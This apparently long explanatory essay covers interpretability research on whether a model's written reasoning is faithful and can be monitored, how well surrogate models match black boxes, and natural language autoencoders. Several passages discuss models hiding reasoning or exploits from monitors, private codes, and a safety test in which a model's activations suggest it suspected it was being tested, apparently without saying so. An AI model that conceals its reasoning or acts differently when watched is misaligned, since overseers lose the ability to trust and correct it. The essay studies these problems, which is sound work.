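- **Paraphrasing.** We write "ten times 23 makes 230" in place of the equation. If the answer changes, the model was using something about the wording besides its meaning, such as a private code.

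A model that answers 322 despite the inserted mistake may have ignored the written steps, or it may have used them and corrected the error. An answer of 326 shows that the text can influence the model, but models rarely encounter mistakes inserted into their own working, so this response may be unusual. The same concern motivates the validity condition for Steerling-8B. The results also depend on difficulty. A test of easy multiplications would show that the written reasoning is mostly unnecessary, but we would learn little from it about the twelve-digit case.

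If editing a model's written reasoning changes its answer, then the answer depends on that text, but the text may still be uninformative. A bare code word such as "blue" would pass the same test if the answer depended on it.

People who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour may not need it to be fully faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as whether a monitor can use the information available about a model to predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. They give the example of a model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 and leaves that step out of a long multiplication. The reasoning is not completely faithful, because the computation used a fact the text omits, but a monitor that also knows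 this fact can follow it. Omitting the manager's note in the loan example is more serious, because the monitor cannot fill it in from the reasoning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the final output. It tests both on challenging tasks that the model solves, and treats faithfulness separately. Good coverage shows that the written steps would be enough to reach the answer. It doesn't prove that the model used them, though that is more likely if the problem is too hard to solve without writing.

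### Predicting related answers

The evidence so far comes from looking for failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead measures how much an explanation helps predict what the model will do in a related case. For example, the model might read a description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model will say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The predictor knows the original answer both times.

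The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to about 82.1%. This is about 9.6 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, a normalised gain of 35%. A score of zero would mean that the explanations did not help, and a negative score would mean that they made the predictions worse.

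The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets. Six covered health, employment, income and bank marketing, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For the first six, they paired each case with a real record that differed from it in at most two features. Using real records avoids the impossible combinations of features that cause problems for many attribution methods. They averaged the results over five predictor models.

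| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models had the smallest gains, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend with size. Giving a model more room to reason made little difference, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain rising slightly and GPT-5.2's showing no relationship to it.

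This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but weaker evidence that models report on their own workings. A sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could help the predictor no matter who wrote it. The researchers checked this by swapping each explanation for one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. The researchers interpret the difference, which is statistically solid, as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. However, the borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so self-knowledge seems to account for a small part of it.

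Some of the improvement also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that did not happen. When the model kept its answer, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With an explanation, they made this mistake in 12% to 20% of cases. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points of accuracy from the explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12, so an able observer may learn less from a model's explanations than the averages suggest.

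The last column of the table counts explanations after which all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. The principle would apply equally to both cases, so the model's behaviour contradicts it.

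Not every case in that column is so clear, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, and some models give different answers when asked the same question twice. This randomness doesn't explain most of the shortfall, though. Because Gemma 3 27B is inconsistent, even a perfect predictor of its most likely answers would reach a normalised gain of only 91.0%, but the measured gain was 34.9%.

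The researchers think misleading explanations arise mostly because models have trouble putting into words how they use the facts most relevant to the task, rather than because they conceal their use of sensitive facts. On the income data, changing a person's education made misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age did not. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Moral questions were the exception to the encouraging averages. The gain there was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%.

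These figures don't measure whether the answer depended on the explanation. The researchers randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so the averages include explanations written after the answer, which could not have influenced it. They also compared the explanations written for users with the Qwen 3 models' raw chains of thought, which were more likely to have influenced the answer. The explanations for users were consistently more helpful for predicting what the model would do next, perhaps because they averaged 135 words, compared with 722 for the chains of thought.

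The tests also used ordinary yes-or-no questions that gave a model no obvious motive to mislead. The paper does not settle how its results relate to situations where a model might try to hide its reasoning, and it warns that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

### Reasoning that is not written down

If models need to write out their working only because they can do limited computation in a single step, anything that lets them do more per step could reduce that need. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, measures how well models solve problems without a chain of thought. It finds that models do this better as the base model's perplexity falls, and that some architectural changes also help.

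A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the later training that turns it into an assistant. Perplexity measures how well it predicts:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The finding about unwritten reasoning means that progress on this measure has a cost for anyone who relies on reading what models write. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same relationship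 and asks all the leading developers to publish it for their own models.

A looped transformer adds depth more directly, by passing its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets it do more computation between written words. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the chains of thought of earlier models.

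A model that can solve a problem without writing may still rely on the reasoning it writes. For example, a model that could multiply 23 by 14 in one step may still copy its answer from the steps it wrote. When a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, a correct answer after written steps is good evidence that the steps contributed. This argument covers fewer problems as models become able to solve more without writing, and developers have to measure the limits of that ability again for each model.

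Training can also change what the text contains. The OpenAI study finds that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text written by other models can both make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes how reasoning might become less informative even if nobody intends it. The most direct cause is rewarding the reasoning for how it looks. But in most language models the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please a reader could also alter the reasoning. Developers who use the reasoning to find and fix exploitable training tasks might also, over many training runs, end up favouring models whose exploits don't show in their reasoning. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought, which addresses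 the first cause but not the other two.

OpenAI calls its two measures, unaided ability and control over the reasoning, imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the perplexity of OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. GPT-5.2 was the newest OpenAI model in the prediction tests, and the hint tests on QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are older. The successors to these models can do more without written reasoning, so researchers would need to repeat the tests before assuming that the newer models use it to the same extent.

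## Can an explanation replace the whole model?

The reasons a language model writes for its answers are far too short to replace the model. But some explanations are complete models. A list of rules or a small decision tree takes the same inputs as the black box and makes its own predictions, so we can run both and compare them. If they always agree, there seems to be little reason to keep the black box.

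### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues against post hoc explanation on the grounds that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same model in readable form, and we could use it instead. So if a black box is needed, any explanation of it must be inaccurate for some inputs. If an explanation disagrees with the model 10% of the time and readers don't know when, they cannot rely on the explanation, and so have no good reason to trust the model either.

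Rudin adds that an explanation can nearly match the model's predictions while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A linear model could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. She suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" instead.

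One reply is that the argument only covers explanations of the whole model. "With a stable income, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the loan model, but it is incomplete, so the bank still needs the model to decide other applications. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that local explanations may complement a global understanding, and it recommends refining and validating post hoc methods instead of abandoning them. Rudin answers that an incomplete explanation can leave out too much to be useful. In her example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photo of a dog. The maps show which parts of the photo the network uses, but not why it classifies the dog as a husky.

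False explanations can also be useful if people know roughly where they fail, as engineers do with Newtonian mechanics. The 90% argument is strongest when nobody knows where the errors are. But a bank that has both the black box and its simpler imitation can run both on every applicant to find the 10% where they disagree, although agreement on the other 90% doesn't show that the explanation gives the right reasons.

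Hybrid models divide the work in a similar way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes models in which readable rules decide the cases inside a stated region and a black box decides the rest. The share of cases that the rules decide measures how much of the black box they have replaced.

A readable model doesn't answer every question either. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the objection that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that the user should accept it. Reading a model's formula doesn't show that either. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the example of four very different data sets that produce almost the same regression line. Someone who sees only the line cannot tell which data set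 produced it, or which training examples influenced it most. Leblanc concludes that people should apply explanation methods to readable models too.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's practical claim is that high-stakes decisions rarely need a black box. Her best-known evidence is a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
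- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list in data from Florida. It searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, for example, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took under a minute and proved that no other list built from the candidate rules scored better.

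On data from Broward County, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, which creates more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

This is good evidence that the list could replace COMPAS, but it does not make the list an explanation of COMPAS. CORELS learned from records of who was arrested, not from COMPAS scores. Two models can be equally accurate and still give different predictions for many people. If each is right about 70 people out of 100, their predictions could differ for as many as 60.

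COMPAS is also an unusual black box because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about models that are too complicated to follow. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is more relevant. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed just as well on the data, and a team that included her won a prize with one.

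Rudin also offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. If the Rashomon set, the set of models with nearly equal accuracy, is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a theory, and whether it applies to a given task depends on how large the set is.

Later work supports the claim for some tasks but not for others. Vidal and Ferry see the Rashomon set as an opportunity to choose a simpler model without losing accuracy, but they also report that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, where forests and other combinations of trees still dominate. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of offences. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, but allows that one could exist. Open-ended text looks like a harder case, since even Steerling-8B,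 which has thousands of labelled concepts, computes most of its output in ordinary layers that nobody can read.

### The replacement test

Whether a particular explanation could replace a particular model is something we can test. The simpler model is called a surrogate, and the test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the black box on them and fit the surrogate to its outputs.
3. Measure how closely the surrogate matches the black box on inputs held back from the fitting. This is the surrogate's fidelity.
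4. Repeat the measurement on other kinds of input.

LIME carries out the first two steps around a single prediction, while a global surrogate has to cover every input. For decisions, fidelity can be the share on which the two models agree. For scores, a common measure is

R² = 1 − (average squared difference between the two models) / (variance of the black box's scores)

Here are two surrogates for the loan model:

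| Stable income (A) | No missed payments (B) | Loan model | "Approve if A" | 0.15 + 0.5A + 0.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2, refuse | Refuse | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3, refuse | Refuse | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6, approve | Approve | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9, approve | Approve | 0.85 |

The income rule ignores payment history but matches every decision the model makes at the bank's current threshold. It could therefore replace the model, but only while the bank keeps that threshold. If the bank raised the threshold to 0.7, the rule would still approve the applicant who scores 0.6, even though that score would now be too low.

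The additive formula in the last column would make the right decisions at either threshold. It is off by 0.05 for every applicant, so the average squared difference is 0.0025. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the variance of the scores is 0.075, and R² is about 0.97. But the formula is wrong for every applicant about the effect of payment history, because it adds 0.2 for a clean record, while the model adds 0.1 or 0.3 depending on income.

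We could make the surrogate perfect by adding a term for the interaction, but that would give us back the original formula. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains that, in general, a surrogate often has to be more complex to be accurate, which makes it harder to read. It therefore advises against judging a method by a single point on this trade-off.

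Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. If every real applicant has both qualities or neither, the rule "approve anyone with no missed payments" has perfect fidelity on real applicants but only 50% on all four combinations. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of how outsiders can copy a model by querying it, reports fidelity on two sets of inputs. One set is spread evenly over the whole range, to show how well the copy matches the model across that range. The other consists of real test cases, to show how well it matches on the inputs it is likely to receive.

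### Extracting a decision tree

Craven and Shavlik showed in the 1990s, using their TREPAN algorithm, that a small decision tree could match a neural network on most test cases. But a tree runs out of data as it grows. With 404 training examples, five rounds of even splits leave about 13 in each branch, too few to choose the next split reliably.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, get around this by generating new examples wherever the tree needs them. Their algorithm first estimates how the training inputs are distributed, then starts with a tree that has no splits. To split a branch, it draws new inputs that would reach that branch, runs the black box on them, and picks the feature and threshold that best separate the outputs. It keeps splitting the branch where a split would help most until the tree reaches a chosen size.

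In tests on 12 combinations of data and model, these trees always matched the black box better than trees from CART, a standard algorithm, but often only slightly. For a forest that classified breast tumours, their fidelity was 0.957, against 0.945 for CART, on a scale (F1) where 1 means the tree and the forest pick out exactly the same cases. The gap was larger for a forest trained on prostate cancer data, at 0.900 against 0.818.

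Bastani and colleagues also checked whether repeated extractions from one black box gave the same tree. They extracted ten trees from a forest that predicted diabetes risk and compared the splits at matching positions. With 2,000 new inputs per split, an average of 52% of the splits were identical, compared with 22% for an older extraction method. With 20,000 inputs, the figures were 67% and 25%, so even in the best case about a third of the splits could have been different in another extraction.

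They prove that as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges on the one this split-by-split procedure would build with unlimited data, which may still differ from the black box. Even a tree that copied the diabetes forest perfectly would be a weak model, since the forest's own F1 score against patients' actual outcomes was only 0.24.

### Compiling a forest into one tree

For forests, it is possible to remove the error altogether. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, turn a forest into a single decision tree that makes the same decision on every possible input. The method works because a forest only ever compares features with a fixed set of thresholds. These thresholds cut the space of inputs into boxes, and every input inside a box gets the same decision. The algorithm then looks for the shallowest tree that separates the boxes correctly:

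depth of a region = 0 if all its boxes get the same decision; otherwise 1 + the smallest value, over all possible splits, of the greater depth of the two halves

The algorithm solves small regions, stores the results and reuses them for larger ones. The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of features. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even checking that a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard.

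The resulting tree can be much larger than the forest. Suppose a forest has nine tiny trees that each test a different yes-or-no condition, and the majority decides. Together they have 18 leaves, the end points where a tree gives its output. A single tree has to keep testing conditions until one side has five votes. That can happen in 252 ways, so the tree needs 252 leaves. The forest is smaller because it adds up the votes, while a single tree needs a separate path for each sequence of votes that settles the result.

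Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each at most three splits deep. The table gives average numbers of leaves over ten runs.

| Data | Whole forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |

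The breast cancer result complicates Rudin's argument. The exact tree always matches the forest's decisions, but it has 890 leaves, too many for anyone to read. A perfectly faithful explanation can therefore be as hard to follow as the black box, and replacing the black box with it would gain nothing. The FICO result fits her argument much better, because a tree with only 39 leaves reproduces all of the forest's decisions.

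Most of the extra leaves describe what the forest does with inputs unlike any in the training data, as the last column shows. Pruning removes any split that has no training examples on one side, which shrinks the breast cancer tree from 2,279 leaves to 36. The pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on inputs unlike the training data. Its accuracy on new cases was 94.6%, compared with 95.3% for the forest. On the COMPAS and FICO data, accuracy did not change.

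Vidal and colleagues chose these data sets because forests clearly outperformed single trees trained by CART. The pruned trees show that a single tree could do about as well as the forest, but CART had failed to find it. This supports Rudin's view that accurate, readable models often exist, though here the researchers needed a black box to find them. Rudin accepts using black boxes as a step towards a final model.

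The forests in these experiments were very small, and the time needed to find the smallest exact tree grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version still guarantees a perfect match but produces trees with about 20% more leaves on average. It took less than a minute on a data set with 50 features and more than 130,000 examples. Vidal and Ferry describe newer methods that keep a forest as several trees but remove as many as possible without changing any decision. Some of these methods require a match only on plausible inputs, so they can remove more trees. Replacing a neural network exactly is usually infeasible.

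### High fidelity without the advantage

Most surrogates are approximate, and one that matches 92% of a model's behaviour can still lose most of what makes the model good. Suppose each score in the loan example equals the share of applicants with that profile who repay. The additive formula matches the loan model with an R² of 0.97, but it is also the best additive formula that could be fitted directly to the repayment data. The loan model is better than a simple additive model only because it includes the interaction, which the surrogate misses.

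Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar loss in a real data set on medical insurance costs. All the figures in this table are R²:

| Model | Match with the network | Match with actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate, fitted to the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear model, fitted to actual costs | – | 0.78 |

The surrogate imitated the network closely, but it lost all of the network's advantage over the simple linear model and even did worse than that model. This is surprising because a linear fit to the outputs of an accurate network should come close to a linear fit to the costs themselves. The paper does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the linear model, but systematic errors in that particular network may be the reason.

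In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict house prices in California using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in that range and in the richest tenth, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the richest tenth, it was 0.086 smaller, because the network's error had risen from 0.52 to 0.93. Fidelity did not reflect this reversal because it measures how closely the surrogate matches the network's predictions, not the actual prices.

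### Which inputs, and compared with what?

Even as a measure of how closely a surrogate matches the model, an average can hide large errors where they matter most. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network to separate two groups of points in a plane and chose 50 locations where it was almost undecided. At each location, he fitted a simple surrogate to the network's outputs on randomly shifted copies of the point, then tested it on new shifted copies.

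The average squared difference between the surrogate and the network was 0.0536 over all the test points, but 0.1094, about twice as large, within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, while 78.3% were more than 0.7 away, so the overall average mostly reflected how well the surrogate matched the network far from the point being explained.

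Burger also compares each surrogate with a reference predictor, using a score called Target-Model Skill:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's average squared difference from the model) / (reference's average squared difference from the model)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative score means worse than the reference. With a constant prediction as the reference, the average score was 0.742 overall but only 0.258 near the explained points.

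The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Suppose we test the additive surrogate for the loan model only on applicants without a stable income, who score 0.2 or 0.3. If the reference predicts 0.5 for everyone, the average over all applicants, the surrogate's skill is 0.96. If the reference predicts 0.25, the average for this group, the skill is 0, because the surrogate and the reference are both off by 0.05 for every applicant. A bank that wanted to explain refusals would learn more from the second comparison, since everyone it refuses is in this group.

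Equal fidelity does not guarantee the same explanation either. In another experiment, on census data, Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogates to 250 cases using differently sampled inputs. Shuffling the features, which breaks the relationships between them, changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8% when a new sample was drawn without shuffling. Yet the surrogates matched the black box about equally well, with an average squared difference of 0.0066 with shuffling and 0.0064 without.

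### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers usually cannot study the inside of a commercial language model, because the company provides only its outputs. They often study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. This is a different kind of replacement, because nobody trained the open model to imitate the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this approach works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

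Their main test used yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they measured how closely the log-odds of the answers matched. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured how closely the resulting changes in log-odds matched. The median R² was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. When they deleted single words, the agreement on effects fell to 0.168. So even when two models gave similar answers, those answers often depended on different parts of the text.

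Part of the gap arises because any two competent models will lean towards yes when the correct answer is yes and towards no when it is no, which is enough to produce a high overall match between their answers. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the match was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deletions. Among those that both models also answered correctly, the match was lower for answers (0.214) than for deletions (0.559). The high overall figure for answers therefore partly reflects agreement on easy distinctions, and is a poor guide to whether one model can explain another.

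Similarity inside the models was no better a guide. Attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier word, matched closely between open models, with a median R² of 0.904. But one model's attention weights barely predicted how deletions affected another model, with a median R² of 0.002. A researcher who saw two models attend to the same words could easily make the mistake of concluding that those words determined both models' answers.

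For some questions, an open model can still help predict what mattered to a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's own answer. In the top third, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. On the remaining questions, it was right 47% of the time. The ranking uses only Qwen's behaviour, so a researcher can tell in advance which guesses are more reliable.

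All of this required access to the closed models' answer probabilities. The Claude and GPT-5 families do not provide them, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave those models out. A researcher who uses an open model to explain a Claude or GPT-5 model therefore cannot check the match in this way.

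## Can an explanation replace part of a network?

A single readable model rarely matches a large neural network on every input, and a tree that matches a forest exactly may be too big to read. Researchers can instead explain one part of a network, replace that part with the explanation, and leave the rest unchanged. The part might be a component, such as a block of artificial neurons, or an activation, which is the list of numbers the network produces at one point in its calculation.

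This test is stricter than the ones used for sparse autoencoders, in which a description scored well if it helped someone recognise which words activated a pattern. Here the description must contain enough information to rebuild the activation, so leaving out anything important should cause an error in the reconstruction.

### Distance and output

We can measure what a rebuilt activation has lost by calculating how far its numbers are from the original ones, or by running the network with the rebuilt activation in place and seeing how much worse the output is.

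The usual measure of distance is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between rebuilt and original activations) / (average squared distance between original activations and their mean)

A score of 1 means the copy is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the mean. The score is calculated in the same way as a surrogate's R², but applied to a list of numbers.

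Replacing an activation with a reconstruction that has a high FVE can still change the network's output. Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first is 10 or −10, the second is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. If a description gives only the first number, we can reproduce that number exactly and guess 0 for the second. The average squared error is 1 and the total variance is 101, so the FVE is 0.99. But if the rest of the network answers "yes" when the second number is positive and "no" when it is negative, its answers after the replacement are no better than chance.

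### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that rebuilds activations from ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the language model they want to explain:

1. They run text through the original model and record an activation at one position, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
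2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the model's layers up to that point. It reads the description, without seeing the activation, and outputs a list of numbers.
4. The squared distance between this list and the original activation is the error. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while ordinary training moves the reconstructor's output closer to the original.

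Unmodified copies do badly at this because language models aren't trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word. The researchers therefore start with a simpler task. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text up to the chosen position and summarizes what a language model would need to consider there. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This stage gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction error then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much training.

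So about half of the final score comes from a stage that only trains the two copies to work with summaries of the text. Much of an activation apparently encodes text the model has already processed, and a description could score fairly well by capturing that part, even if it doesn't show what the model will do next.

The descriptions can still contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. For nearly every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate from the text alone, so the information was also in the text.

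### Hidden codes and false claims

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, like the one in which a selector network passed on a comma or a full stop. In some early runs without the summary stage, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished versions for a code by rewriting the descriptions and measuring the FVE again. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the gap did not widen during training. Translation would disrupt a code based on exact wording. Shortening the description to two or three sentences and removing contradictory statements each lowered the FVE substantially. Both changes remove information, so the researchers don't regard the drop as clear evidence of a code, but they think enough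 further training would probably produce one.

These checks cannot detect a code that depends on which statements the verbalizer makes, because translation preserves false statements as well as true ones. False statements are common. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

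A false claim can help the reconstructor if it points to the right subject. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims increased the error most, and removing false claims related to the text increased it more than removing unrelated false ones. The differences were too noisy to show which kind each claim in a single description was. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues more generally that the reconstructor's response to a changed claim can differ from the model's own sensitivity to it, and that it does in practice.

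Anthropic's researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions. They based this advice on claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody knows whether the advice works equally well for claims about a model's reasoning.

Those are the claims that matter most to people investigating a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a safety test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding. The model never wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of its activations suggested this suspicion in 16% of cases, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The rate of apparent suspicion also changed as expected when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, or altered the activations to strengthen or weaken the model's representation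 of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, accepts these checks as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. The checks do not settle whether "suspicion" is the right word for that state, or whether it affects what the model does.

Descriptions can also lead researchers to evidence that doesn't depend on the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

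Descriptions with a better FVE are not always more useful for such work. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several measures over 500 rounds of training on Qwen3-8B. All improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer and at indicating the period of a book. The likely reason is that training rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, which may not be what an investigator needs. Directly rewarding true claims made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but only when this was done in a short final stage. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

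Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether such tools help predict if editing the prompt will change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

### Editing the text

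If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should let us change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the reconstructor turn both versions of the description into activations. They added the difference between the two, Δ, to the original activation h:

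new activation = h + α × |h| × Δ/|Δ|

Here |h| is the length of the original activation, and α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Text full of the word "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change to the activation did, even though the edit did not name an odd number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers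 could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Both experiments add a change to the original activation rather than replacing it, so everything the description missed is still there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not appear to report a general test of how well the model performs with rebuilt activations. In the closest trial, they replaced the activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently made the older Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals numerically, so we don't know how much of its ability the model would keep if it ran on the rebuilt ones.

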